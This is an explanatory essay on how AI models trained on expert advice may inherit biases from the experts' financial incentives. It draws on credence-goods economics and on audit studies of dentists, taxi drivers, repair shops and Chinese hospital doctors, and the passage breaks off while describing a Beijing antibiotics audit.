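# Learning from Experts with Conflicted Incentives: What Imitation and Preference Learning Absorb

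## Paid experts and the models that learn from them

AI systems that give advice about teeth, drugs, investments or car repairs learn much of that advice from human experts. Many of those experts earn more for recommending some options than others. If the extra income shifts their advice, a model that learns from it may pick up the same shift, even though the model has no financial incentive.

Dentistry in Northern Ireland is a convenient example because the fees are public. Suppose an adult comes for a check-up and the dentist finds a small patch of early decay in a back tooth, which may spread or stop. The dentist can advise waiting and looking again in six months, or can drill and fill now. The British Dental Association's *Health Service Fees Guide for Northern Ireland 2026* (2026) lists £11.39 for the examination, which the dentist earns either way, and a further £15.06 for a one-surface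 amalgam filling. A patient who pays charges contributes £12.05 towards the filling. Courses of treatment above a certain limit need the health service's approval in advance, but Family Practitioner Services' *Amendments to the Statement of Dental Remuneration (SDR)* (2026) puts that limit at £440, far above the fee for a single filling.

Suppose a software company buys ten years of records from this practice and others like it, and trains a model to give dental advice. Each record contains the patient's age, the state of the tooth and what the dentist advised. The company does not collect data on how much the dentist earned from the advice.

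### Credence goods and mistreatment

Economists call dental care a credence good, meaning a service whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, often even after the seller has delivered it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter contrast credence goods with search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can judge by drinking. A patient cannot judge a filling in either way, because even if the tooth does not hurt afterwards, it might not have hurt without the filling.

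The gap in knowledge is one part of the problem that Darby and Karni identified. The other, as Chiu and Karni (2020) explain in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, is that one person can diagnose and treat more cheaply than two, so the dentist who says a tooth needs a filling is usually the one who will place it.

*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) uses the example of a car with a leaking cooler to illustrate the three things that can go wrong.

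- **Undertreatment** is a service too limited to solve the problem. The mechanic replaces the gasket when the whole cooler has failed, and a few days later the leak is back.
- **Overtreatment** is a more extensive service than the problem requires, so that the extra cost exceeds the extra benefit. The mechanic replaces the cooler when a gasket would have done.
- **Overcharging** is billing for a more expensive service than the one delivered. The mechanic replaces the gasket and charges for a cooler.

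The definition of overtreatment compares a treatment's costs with its benefits, regardless of the provider's motives. A filling can count as overtreatment even if it does the patient a little good or the dentist sincerely believed in it. Much of the economic literature nevertheless calls all such cases fraud.

Which problem a client should expect depends on what the client can observe. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, ask the reader to imagine owning a garage. If the customer cannot see the repair and pays only when the car runs, a dishonest owner does the small job and bills for the large one; actually doing the large job would add cost and no income. If the customer asks to see the replaced parts, that trick fails, and the owner has to carry out the unnecessary repair in order to charge for it. Dental patients are mostly in the second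 position. They know whether someone drilled their tooth. What they don't know is whether it needed drilling, so overtreatment is the main worry in the running example. (Where training data come from bills, overcharging matters as well, since a phantom filling and a needless one look the same on an invoice.)

Competition might prevent some of this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that sellers will post prices that remove the incentive to cheat if customers are alike, if a customer who accepts a diagnosis also accepts the treatment, and if either the customer can verify the service or the seller is liable for one that fails. When customers can verify the service, these prices equalise profits across treatments, and a mechanic who makes the same profit on a gasket as on a cooler has no financial reason to recommend the wrong one. In Chiu and Karni's model, however, customers differ in how much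 they mind waiting or getting a second opinion, suppliers differ in the length of their queues, and no equilibrium is free of fraud. The dispute matters for machine learning because if markets reliably equalised profits, expert records would need no correction for pay. It matters less for the Northern Irish dentist, who works to an official scale of fees and cannot reprice a filling to match the profit on waiting.

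### What each payment scheme rewards

The margin, m, is the extra profit an expert makes from one recommendation over the alternative. For the filling, it is £15.06 minus the cost of materials and of the time in the chair. The sign of m shows which recommendation a contract encourages. The next section builds a formal model of advice around m.

Payment for each service is called fee-for-service, and Roland and Dudley (2015), in *How Financial and Reputational Incentives Can Be Used to Improve Medical Care*, list overprovision first among its disadvantages. But different fee-for-service arrangements affect different parts of the advice. A fee per consultation rewards visits. If the dentist earned £11.39 for each examination and nothing for fillings, the fee would give them no reason to drill rather than wait, but it would give them a reason to say "come back in three months" when a year would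 do. Roland and Dudley add that fee-for-service encourages short visits.

A fee per prescription gives doctors an incentive to end a visit by writing one. The Northern Irish guide lists a fee of £6.13 for issuing a prescription. The incentive is stronger where doctors sell the drugs they prescribe and keep the profit. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe the separation of doctors from pharmacies as an institution that breaks this link between prescribing and profit.

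An expert paid per referral is paid by whoever receives the client. This rewards the expert for making referrals and for sending clients to the party that pays. Some industries accept the practice, but in US federal health programmes it is a crime, and a physician can break the law even when the patient needed the service. *Fraud & Abuse Laws*, a guide for new physicians from the HHS Office of Inspector General, lists overuse of services and patient steering among the effects of such payments.

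A salary pays experts for their time, whatever they recommend. A salaried dentist therefore gains almost nothing by recommending a filling, or loses slightly if drilling is more trouble than waiting. *Physician payment methods* describes an incentive to reduce the quantity of care, but Roland and Dudley warn that the savings can disappear if salaried doctors order needless tests or refer patients elsewhere. *Policy‐Oriented Research on Improved Physician Incentives for Higher Value Health Care* points out that employers often set targets for appointments or scans per hour, which can bring back some of the pressure of a fee.

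Capitation pays an expert a fixed sum per month or year for each patient on their list. A dentist paid this way earns the same income whether or not they treat anyone, so every filling reduces their profit. This tends to encourage undertreatment. It also rewards prevention, since healthy mouths cost less to look after, and gives the practice a reason to prefer taking on healthy patients.

Real contracts mix capitation with fees for each treatment. A Northern Irish practice receives £4.43 a month in capitation for a nine-year-old, and the guide also lists a fee of £32.95 for a tooth-coloured filling in the biting surface of one tooth, with no charge to the family. The monthly payment does not change with the treatment, so the filling fee still determines whether the practice gains or loses money by doing the filling. Scotland also combines the two kinds of payment, as the British Dental Association's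 *Scotland* (2026) shows.

A fee can only influence decisions that the expert controls. Paying a radiologist for each scan may do no harm if someone else orders the scans and the radiologist has no stake in the equipment. Surgeons and dentists, however, help decide whether the treatment they are paid for goes ahead. The Scottish Government's *Fees for New Determination I* (2023) set fees of £9.80 for a review examination and £15.90 for a single-surface filling, as part of a reform that promised dentists more clinical freedom and less bureaucracy. There are good clinical reasons for this, but it also leaves dentists with more decisions that a profit margin could influence.

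### How models learn from experts

Imitation learning means training a model to give the advice that experts gave in similar cases. The training data are demonstrations, each a recorded case paired with an expert's advice. The model is a large formula with adjustable numbers. For each case, it returns a probability for every possible piece of advice. In a dental case, for example, it might return 30 per cent for filling the tooth and 70 per cent for waiting. The training program compares these probabilities with what the dentist actually advised, adjusts the numbers to make that advice slightly more probable, and repeats this for the next case. With enough data, the model's probabilities come close to how often the experts gave each piece of advice. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, writes the experts' behaviour as a policy π₀, a rule that gives the chance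 of each treatment for each kind of patient, and describes imitation as the search for the policy closest to π₀. That search does not take into account how the patients fared. Weisenthal imagines a community of doctors who prescribe statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, based only on cholesterol readings. A model that imitates them will do the same, regardless of whether the patients benefit.

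Preference learning uses people's choices or comparisons to infer a score for how good each answer is, then trains a model to score highly. In a typical set-up, a chatbot writes two answers to one question and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, engineers fit a reward model, a function that tends to give higher scores to the kind of answer people picked. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the human text it first learned to imitate. The reward model can score answers that no person has read, so a modest number of judgments can shape a very large number of replies. But the score tracks what the judges liked, which Weisenthal distinguishes from what benefits a patient. If the judges came mainly from a community keen on diet and exercise, the chatbot would probably favour those over statins, even though the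 judges' tastes don't affect which treatment works.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a goal, in the form of a score, and searches for behaviour that earns it. For example, a program might go through a dentist's decisions and look for the weights on future toothache, loss of healthy tooth and expense to the patient that would make those decisions the best available. A model that has learned the goal can handle cases unlike any in the records, and might even serve the goal better than the dentist did. But many goals fit the same behaviour. A dentist might fill teeth early for fear of missing decay, or to earn the fee. If the program's list of possible goals leaves out the fee, it has to attribute the early fillings to something else.

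### How expert advice reaches a model

Expert advice gets into these methods by three routes, the most direct of which is records of practice. Medical notes, for example, are ready-made demonstrations. Weisenthal describes a language model that reads the patient's complaint, the findings and the doctor's assessment in a note, and learns to produce the treatment plan that follows.

Published text is the second route, and it supplies most of the training material for general chatbots. According to Weisenthal, a model trained mostly on online discussions of statin side effects will tend to emphasize side effects, while one trained mostly on medical guidelines will tend to repeat the guidelines.

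The third route is to hire experts. An AI company may ask dentists to write example answers, which serve as demonstrations, or to grade the model's answers, and the grades train a reward model. The company pays for the writing or grading, so a dentist gains nothing from recommending a filling in an example answer. Dentists may still bring habits from paid practice to this work. A later section covers what each route transmits.

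One system can use all three. Peking University describes an "AI Doctor Agent" that is named after the physician Zhang Tao and runs on a general model from the Chinese company Ant Group. Its developers trained it on vascular surgery literature, guidelines and teaching materials, then on Zhang's medical records and consultation dialogues, and then on revisions that fine-tune its answers. According to the South China Morning Post, Ant has put nearly 100 such agents on its Alipay payment app, each modelled on a well-known specialist and trained by that doctor's team.

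Whichever route the advice takes, the training data usually include the case and the advice but not the adviser's pay. Northern Ireland has salaried dentists as well as dentists on the fee scale, and the memorandum from Family Practitioner Services lists changes to their pay under separate headings. Suppose the two groups advise differently about the same patch of early decay. If a company trains a model on their pooled records without noting each dentist's contract, the model will recommend some blend of the two, and the data will not show why the advice varied. Keeping the billing codes is of limited help. A code shows that a filling earned £15.06, but every dentist on the scale earns the same fee, so the codes provide no comparison with a dentist who had nothing to gain.

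A model's inherited incentive bias is the part of its departure from the client's interest that comes from how its human sources were paid. The rest has other causes, since dentists also fill teeth early because of training, conviction or fear of a complaint, and a model that copies them will fill early whatever the cause. The size of the bias depends first on how much the profit margin on a filling changes the dentist's advice.

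## How pay changes the advice an expert gives

Economists usually start from Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model of an expert who both finds and fixes a fault. The model is easiest to follow using the leaking car and the numbers from a later laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

A gasket costs the mechanic 2 points to fit, and a new cooler costs 6. The cooler fixes any leak, while the gasket fixes only a small one. A car that runs is worth 10 points to its owner, and one that still leaks is worth nothing. Customers know that half of them need the cooler, but they can't tell whether they need it themselves.

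The mechanic first posts a price for each job. A customer who dislikes the prices can stay away, and both then get 1.6 points. If the customer comes in, the mechanic diagnoses the fault without error, does one of the two jobs and charges one of the two prices. Afterwards the customer knows only whether the car runs. A car that needs only a gasket runs just as well with a new cooler, so the customer can notice a mistake only if the mechanic replaces the gasket when the car needed a cooler.

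### What a self-interested expert does

Suppose the mechanic cares only about money, and no rule limits the repair or the bill. The mechanic then profits most by fitting a gasket to every car and charging for a cooler. Customers who anticipate this expect a running car half the time, which is worth 5 points on average. They want to keep at least 1.6 points and prices are in whole points, so they will pay at most 3. At that price the mechanic makes 1 point, less than the 1.6 from staying idle, so no repairs are sold. Honest repairs would have cost 4 points on average and produced 10. If several garages compete and each can serve more than one customer, repairs are sold at a price of 3, but every car gets a gasket.

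Now suppose the customer can verify which job the mechanic did, so the mechanic has to charge the price for that job. The customer still doesn't know whether the car needed it. The mechanic's choice depends on each job's markup, which is its price minus its cost. The margin m is the markup on the cooler minus the markup on the gasket.

At prices of 3 for the gasket and 7 for the cooler, both markups are 1 and m is zero. The mechanic earns the same whatever the diagnosis, so lying about it brings in no extra money. If the mechanic does the right job, the customer pays 5 on average for a car worth 10.

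If the price of the cooler rises to 9, its markup becomes 3, so m is 2. A self-interested mechanic now fits a cooler to every car. Owners with a small leak pay 9 instead of 3 and are satisfied, although each needless cooler wastes 4 points of parts and labour. If the price falls to 5 instead, the mechanic would lose a point on every cooler, so every car gets a gasket and half the cars still leak.

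In the model, a garage has reason to post prices of 3 and 7 rather than 3 and 9, because customers can infer the mechanic's incentives from the price list. At 3 and 9 they expect to pay 9 every time, which leaves them 1 point, so they stay away. In their working paper, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter calculate that customers will accept prices that reward overtreatment only if the cooler costs 8 or less. A garage with no rivals could therefore make at most 2 points per customer by fitting coolers to everyone. It could make 4 by posting prices of 6 and 10, with equal markups, and repairing each car correctly. Customers pay only for the service they expect, so overtreatment reduces the garage's own profit. Competition lowers the prices but keeps the markups equal. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), in which AI agents play the same game,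 shows that a garage posting 3 and 7 would take the customers of any rival that posted different prices.

Now suppose the mechanic is liable for leaving the car running but can charge either price, because the customer can't see which job was done. As in the earlier garage example, the mechanic does the cheapest repair that works and charges for a cooler every time. Customers expect this and look only at the higher price, which becomes a flat fee of 8 points if there is one garage and 5 if there are several. Owners with small leaks overpay, which covers the cost of coolers for everyone else.

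If both protections apply, overtreatment is the only remaining risk, and it disappears if the larger job doesn't carry the larger markup. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's taxi example, the meter records the route and the passenger pays on arrival. A fixed charge at the start of each ride makes several short trips more attractive to the driver than one long detour.

### When the market solves the problem

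Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that prices alone can keep self-interested experts honest when customers are alike, the same expert diagnoses and treats them, and either the treatment is verifiable or the expert is liable.

When customers differ in how likely they are to need a cooler, a garage that dominates the market can sell honest advice as a premium product. It offers one price list with equal markups on gaskets and coolers for customers who probably have a small leak, and a second list with a cheaper cooler for customers who probably need one. Everyone who chooses the second list gets a cooler without a serious diagnosis, including some who needed only a gasket. Competition between garages removes this problem.

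Having the same expert diagnose and treat matters less when customers can verify the treatment, because prices close to cost give them little reason to shop around. It matters more when customers rely on liability alone. A flat fee overcharges people with small leaks, so a rival can win them over by offering only gasket repairs at a lower price. Customers then try the cheaper garage first. Everyone eventually gets the right repair, but those who turn out to need a cooler pay for a second diagnosis elsewhere.

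Dulleck and Kerschbamer accept that real customers are never exactly alike. Liability and verification are also hard to achieve in medicine, where a treatment can fail through no fault of the doctor and a court can't measure a patient's pain. They list dentistry among the markets where customers can probably verify the treatment, but later ask how a patient would know whether the dentist had done a root canal and a crown or just the crown. The first view seems right for a simple filling.

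The proof also requires customers to know what each treatment costs the expert, so that they can work out the markups. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this "a very strong assumption". A patient in Northern Ireland can look up the £15.06 fee for a filling but has no easy way to find out what the materials and chair time cost the dentist. Families pay nothing for a child's filling, so a high fee would not put them off. On an official fee scale, m is close to zero only if the people who set the fees made it that way.

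Equal markups also leave the mechanic with no financial reason to be honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that the mechanic will do the right job anyway, and argue that even a slight dislike of cheating would be enough to make him do it.

### What happened in the laboratory

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested these predictions on 936 undergraduates, who played as sellers or customers for 16 rounds and earned 14 euros on average. The game had 16 versions, which varied in whether sellers were liable, whether customers could verify their treatment, whether sellers competed, and whether customers could recognise sellers they had met before. In the four basic versions, the computer paired each customer with a random, anonymous seller in every round.

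| Rules | Trade predicted | Trade observed | Share of possible gains achieved | Undertreatment when the customer needed the large treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiable treatment | 100% | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability | 100% | 82% | 84% | ruled out |
| Both | 100% | 82% | 81% | ruled out |

Liability worked roughly as the theory predicted. Verifiable treatment should have worked just as well, but it had no significant effect on trade or the gains from trade.

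One reason is that sellers rarely posted equal markups, which appeared in only about 4% of price pairs in the version with verifiable treatment. The most common pair was 6 and 8, which looks fair because an honest seller and the customer would each make 3 points on average. But the markups are 4 and 2, so a seller gains 2 points by giving the small treatment to someone who needs the large one. Customers often accepted such prices, and on average they earned less than the 1.6 points they would have had by staying out. They also learned slowly. In the versions without liability, 32% traded again in the round after an undertreatment, compared with 57% after a successful treatment.

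Equal markups didn't guarantee honesty either. When sellers posted them, they gave the large treatment to about 40% of the customers who needed only the small one. That figure comes from very few cases, since sellers posted equal markups only 29 times in this version, but Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter saw much the same behaviour when they, rather than the sellers, set the prices. The most common equal-markup prices were 4 for the small treatment and 8 for the large one, which give the seller 2 points either way. A customer with a small problem gets 6 points after the small treatment and 2 after the large one. A seller who resents earning less than the customer can therefore make their earnings equal by giving the large treatment, without losing any points.

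In *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2016) ran new experiments to sort sellers by how they weigh their own earnings against the customer's. They concluded that differences in how sellers do this can explain why equal markups fail. In the working-paper version, less than a quarter of the participants behaved as self-interest predicts.

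Other sellers were more honest than the theory predicts. In the version with no rules, 27% of sellers gave every customer the right treatment in all 16 rounds, even though they gave up 4 points with each large treatment. With verifiable treatment, the figure was 16%. Given how often customers traded, a typical seller treated seven or eight people, about half of whom needed the large treatment, so these sellers had few temptations to undertreat. At the other extreme, 29% of sellers with no rules and 39% with verifiable treatment gave the small treatment every time. The average rates of undertreatment therefore include both groups.

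Competition lowered prices by about two points and increased trade, but it didn't make sellers more honest overall. Letting customers recognise sellers had little effect where sellers were already liable or customers could already verify the treatment. Where neither was true, it increased trade and reduced overcharging, but didn't reduce undertreatment. Customers could remember only their own dealings with a seller, so a cheat's reputation didn't spread.

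Overtreatment was rare, at 6% or less in all four basic versions. This is weak evidence about medicine, because the students set their own prices and almost never chose ones that rewarded overtreatment. In health care, as Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter point out, someone else usually sets the fees, and an insurer often pays them. Diagnosis is also uncertain, so a doctor who could be sued for doing too little has a reason to do more. The field studies in the next section are a better guide to experts who are paid fixed fees, like the Northern Irish dentist.

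### How a cheap fix can bring the client back

In the laboratory, experts undertreated clients because the small treatment usually paid better. Undertreatment can also happen when the large treatment pays better, if clients can come back.

*Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models a client who can make two visits. Some experts are honest, others care only about profit, and the client can't tell which is which. Finding a new expert takes more effort than returning to the first one.

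Prices are again 3 and 9, with markups of 1 and 3. A car needs a new cooler. An honest mechanic fits one and makes 3 points. A dishonest mechanic first fits a gasket and makes 1 point. When the car leaks again, the owner knows the fault is serious and any garage will now recommend a cooler. Going back to the first garage is less trouble than finding another, so the owner returns, even after realising that the mechanic cheated. The mechanic then fits the cooler and makes another 3 points, for a total of 4.

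The same mechanic still fits coolers to cars that need only gaskets, because that pays 3 points instead of 1. These prices led only to overtreatment when customers had one visit, but now they lead to undertreatment as well. When the fault is serious, the mechanic makes 1 point more over the two visits by fitting the gasket first, even though m, based on the price list alone, is 2 in favour of the cooler.

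The trick depends on clients accepting the cheap repair. With these markups, it pays if clients accept a recommended gasket at least three-quarters as often as a recommended cooler. Clients who think their problem is probably minor are suspicious when an expert recommends the expensive repair, so dishonest experts overtreat only some of them. Clients who think their problem is probably serious are suspicious when an expert recommends the cheap one, which limits the use of the gasket as bait.

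When finding another expert is harder, clients are more willing to accept the first recommendation, and Xu and colleagues find that both kinds of bad advice become more common. Having more honest experts in the market can leave clients worse off overall, because clients become more trusting and the remaining dishonest experts can exploit them more.

The main version of the model keeps prices fixed and assumes that a failed first repair harms the client only through its price and the need for another trip. But delay can also make a decaying tooth worse. The result also depends on the client returning to the same expert. If people were angry enough to accept any reasonable expense or inconvenience to go elsewhere, the mechanic would lose the second sale and have no reason to start with a gasket.

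### The running example

The self-interested mechanic switches completely from one treatment to the other when m changes sign, but real sellers respond more gradually. In the laboratory version with verifiable treatment, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter compared price pairs in which the price of the large treatment was 8. When the small treatment was also priced at 8, sellers undertreated every customer who needed the large one. As the price of the small treatment fell towards 4 and its markup advantage disappeared, undertreatment fell step by step to zero.

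Their working paper proposes that mistreating a customer troubles a seller's conscience, and that each seller cheats only if the extra profit outweighs that discomfort. Since some sellers mind more than others, more of them cheat as the profit grows. This explains the gradual response, but not why some sellers overtreated when they had nothing to gain.

A simple formula captures a gradual response to pay. Let b be the client's net benefit from a treatment, after subtracting its costs and harms, and let m be the expert's margin on recommending it. The incentive weight λ measures how much the advice responds to the margin relative to the client's benefit. The expert recommends the treatment with probability

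σ(b + λm), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, which is 50% at zero and approaches 100% for large positive numbers and 0% for large negative ones. We can picture the dentist forming a rough impression of b, adding λm for the fee, and recommending the filling if the total is above zero. The impression is sometimes too high or too low, so two patients with the same b can get different advice.

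Suppose the dentist in the early-decay example sees some patients for whom a filling would do more harm than good (b = −1) and others who need one (b = 2). A dentist paid per filling has a margin of m = 4, and a salaried dentist has m = 0. We set λ at 0.5, so two points of margin count for as much as one point of benefit to the patient. These numbers are invented for illustration and are not in pounds.

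For a patient who doesn't need the filling, the paid dentist's total is −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, and σ(1) is 73%. The salaried dentist's total is −1, and σ(−1) is 27%. For a patient who needs the filling, the totals are 4 for the paid dentist and 2 for the salaried dentist.

| Chance that the dentist recommends a filling | Salaried (m = 0) | Paid by the filling (m = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient doesn't need it (b = −1) | 27% | 73% |
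| Patient needs it (b = 2) | 88% | 98% |

The salaried dentist's 27% comes from misjudging the benefit to patients, perhaps by misreading an X-ray. Money plays no part, because with m = 0 the term λm is zero however much the dentist likes money. The dentist who earns a fee is just as prone to these mistakes, so the fee accounts for only the difference between 73% and 27%, which is 46 percentage points.

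The fee has the same effect as adding 2 to every patient's benefit. A dentist who earns the fee treats a patient with b = −1 as a salaried dentist would treat one with b = 1. The fee changes recommendations most in doubtful cases. Most patients who clearly need a filling would be recommended one anyway, so the fee raises the recommendation rate among them by only 10 points.

Those 10 points help some patients, because the salaried dentist misses 12% of those who need a filling and the paid dentist misses only 2%. Whether that makes up for the needless fillings depends on what share of patients need one and how serious each mistake is. If half the patients need a filling, the salaried dentist gives the right advice 81% of the time and the paid dentist 63%.

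A single value of λ can also hide large differences between dentists. Suppose 37% of paid dentists ignored the fee and the other 63% recommended a filling to everyone. They would recommend fillings to 73% of the patients who didn't need one, the same as a profession in which every dentist had λ = 0.5. To tell these two situations apart, we would need to know which dentist gave which advice.

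## How much paid experts over-recommend

To measure how much pay distorts advice, a researcher needs to know how often experts recommend something the client doesn't need and how often they would recommend it if they had nothing to gain. In the running example, these rates were 73% and 27%.

Field studies seldom measure both numbers. In an audit study, trained clients with a known problem visit experts and record the advice, so researchers can count the unneeded recommendations. But in most audits, the experts are all paid the same way. Researchers can use insurance claims to compare doctors who are paid differently, but they can't tell from the claims which patients needed their treatment. Two experiments in Beijing hospitals come closest to measuring both.

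### One patient and 180 dentists

The study most like the running example is Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), *Health Services as Credence Goods*, which sent the same man to 180 dentists drawn at random from the 865 in the canton of Zurich. He had a patch of early decay between two teeth, no deeper than the enamel. Four reference dentists examined him, and each independently concluded that he should keep brushing well and have the tooth checked in a year. Swiss treatment guidelines also advise against a filling in such a case. He took the same X-ray to every visit, and the reference dentists re-examined him periodically to make sure that his mouth hadn't changed.

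Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%, with a sampling error of about six points either way) recommended at least one filling. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) give the same rate in the published version. The average quote for the unneeded work was 535 Swiss francs. The 50 dentists proposed between one and six fillings each, on at least 13 different teeth in total. The man did have two even fainter spots of decay and a harmless shadow under an old filling, but these can't account for all 13 teeth.

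The 28% is a rate among patients who don't need a filling. The share of recommended fillings that are needless also depends on how many patients need one. Suppose dentists recommend a filling to everyone who needs it and to 28% of those who don't. If half of all patients need a filling, 22% of the recommended fillings are needless. If only one patient in ten needs a filling, 72% are. A company training a model on dental records therefore can't assume that 28% of the fillings in them were needless.

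Gottschalk and colleagues use similar arithmetic to work out when a second opinion is worth the money. They take the average cost of a check-up, 93 francs, and assume that the second dentist is as likely to overtreat as the first. A patient who has been told to have a filling then saves money on average by asking another dentist if the chance of needing the filling was below 47% to begin with. If the extra visit also takes time and trouble worth 50 francs to the patient, the threshold falls to 32%.

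We can estimate how much of the 28% comes from pay by comparing dentists who gain more from a filling with those who gain less. About 84% of the dentists in the sample owned all or part of their practice, so they kept the profit from a filling. The reference dentists said that the others often work for a fixed income. After adjusting for other features of the dentist and the practice, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that owners were about 16 percentage points more likely to recommend a filling. Taken at face value, this implies a rate of roughly 30% for owners and 14% for the rest, and pay would explain about half of the owners' unneeded recommendations.

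The estimate is uncertain, however. Only about 29 dentists in the sample were not owners, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to one of about 35 points. Dentists also choose whether to buy a practice, and those who do may differ in ways the researchers couldn't record.

Free time was a more reliable predictor. Dentists who recommended a filling could offer their next appointment in 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for those who didn't. Each extra day of waiting was associated with a drop of about one percentage point in the chance of an unneeded filling. This fits the definition of the margin m, which subtracts the cost of the time in the chair. A dentist with gaps in the diary gives up little income by using that time, and so has a larger m than a busy colleague who charges the same. Alternatively, patients may avoid dentists they think are bad, which would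 give those dentists shorter waits.

A practice's price level had no detectable effect on overtreatment, though dentists who charge more should overtreat more if m matters. Gottschalk and colleagues argue that when a dentist has free time, any profitable filling is worth doing, however small the profit. The test was weak because prices differed little between practices. The data can't rule out that increasing prices by a quarter would raise or lower the overtreatment rate by around 20 percentage points.

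The patient's clothes mattered too. On ordinary visits, 38% of dentists recommended a filling when he dressed as a student and 20% when he wore a good suit and an expensive watch. His teeth and his X-ray were the same, so innocent misreading is unlikely to explain the whole 28%. But a dentist looking for profit would presumably have recommended a filling more often to the man in the suit. When the patient mentioned that he had also sent his X-ray to an online advice service, the rate was 27% in either outfit. Averaged over both outfits, mentioning the service made no significant difference.

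### Taxis, computers and cars

*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011) audited taxis because a driver is much less likely to be wrong about the way to a hotel than a dentist is about whether a tooth needs filling. Three men with hidden satellite trackers took 174 rides in Athens, leaving the same taxi stand a minute or two apart for the same destination. One gave the address in Greek, another also said in Greek that he didn't know the city, and the third said both things in English.

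The average ride covered 12.9 kilometres, including an unnecessary detour of 1 kilometre, or 8%. Detours were twice as long for passengers who said they didn't know the city as for the passenger who kept quiet. Drivers applied the wrong tariff in 11% of rides, affecting 19% of the English speakers, who were unlikely to know the Greek rules, but only 7% of the Greek speakers. Honest mistakes about the route or the tariff should be about equally common with all passengers, so these differences point to deliberate cheating. The working paper also found that passengers who looked rich fared worse, but in the published version Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) found no effect of apparent income.

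In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's taxi example, a fixed charge at the start of each ride discourages detours. In Athens that charge was only €1.16, less than the fare for two kilometres. Athens had about 350 taxis per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 280 in London and 210 in Berlin. A driver who finished a ride quickly may have had to wait for the next passenger, like a dentist with no patient booked.

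The taxi study doesn't show how much of the cheating comes from pay, because every driver had the same incentive. Drivers who leased their taxis paid a fixed sum per shift and, like owners, kept all the fares. The researchers would have needed to compare them with drivers on an hourly wage.

Computer repair shops also profit from doing more work. In *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter tested what happens when the customer has less reason to object. According to Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016), testers took computers with the same faulty memory module to 61 Austrian shops, and half of them mentioned that they had insurance. The average bill was about €70 without insurance and more than 80% higher with it. Shops fitted parts that the computer didn't need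 and billed for hours that they hadn't worked.

The extra 80% reflects only the effect of insurance. The shops profited from unnecessary work in both groups, so the uninsured customers' bills may have included some too. *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, by Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, reports a similar effect in another Athens experiment. Some taxi passengers said that their employer would reimburse them, and drivers took more advantage of these passengers than of the others.

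Evidence from garages is harder to interpret. Balafoutas and colleagues discuss an undercover experiment in which Schneider took a car to mechanics and found that unnecessary and inadequate repairs were both common. Schneider couldn't rule out incompetence. The inadequate repairs make it plausible, since a mechanic who is out for money has less reason to miss a fault he could charge for fixing. Reputation made no clear difference to the service. However, Rasch and Waibel found that German garages had more incentive to overcharge when they were in serious financial trouble or cared little about their reputation.

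### Switching off the doctor's gain

In the Beijing experiments, whether the doctor could profit depended on where the patient said they would buy the drugs. Chinese hospitals at the time sold most of the drugs their doctors prescribed, usually for 15% more than the wholesale price. The doctors drew salaries, but their bonuses often depended on the hospital's revenue, and some also took payments from drug companies. The doctor gained none of this from a patient who planned to buy the drugs elsewhere.

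Lu (2014), in *Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions*, compared doctors with and without a financial interest. She and an assistant visited leading hospitals on behalf of an absent relative, which is common in China. The relative was an invented 66-year-old man who needed drugs for his blood sugar and blood pressure. His triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, were a little high but well below the level at which guidelines recommend medication, so he didn't need a prescription for them.

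In half of the visits, the tester said the man wanted his medicines from the hospital, and in the other half that he would buy them near his home. Lu also varied whether he had government insurance, under which she estimated patients paid about 15% of the bill. She assigned the four combinations to doctors at random, with 25 visits for each.

| Doctors who prescribed the unneeded drug | Patient buys at the hospital | Patient buys elsewhere |
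|---|---|---|
| Insured patient | 64% | 28% |
| Uninsured patient | 40% | 40% |

The prospect of a gain raised the rate of unneeded prescriptions for insured patients by 36 percentage points. After adjusting for differences between hospitals and visits, Lu estimates the effect at 35 points, with a margin of error of about 20 points. Doctors who stood to gain also prescribed more of the drugs that the patient did need. Lu calculates that removing the doctors' incentive would cut monthly spending on diabetes and blood pressure drugs by 24% for insured patients.

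Doctors who had nothing to gain from prescribing the unneeded drug still prescribed it to about a third of patients. Lu suggests that some did so out of habit or lack of knowledge, and that others didn't want to disappoint a visitor who had mentioned a concern about triglycerides. A model trained on the records of insured patients who bought from the hospital would learn to prescribe the drug 64% of the time, but only 36 of those percentage points would come from the doctors' incentive.

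For uninsured patients, the doctor's gain made no difference. Lu's explanation is that doctors earn nothing if the bill is so high that the patient leaves without buying. Insurance reduces that risk.

In *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand*, Currie, Lin and Meng (2012) ran a larger experiment with a simpler complaint. They trained 15 students to describe a mild cold or flu, with a slight fever and a sore throat, and sent them on 300 visits to 60 Beijing hospitals. Chinese guidelines allow antibiotics only when symptoms and tests confirm a bacterial infection, so the doctors should not have prescribed any.

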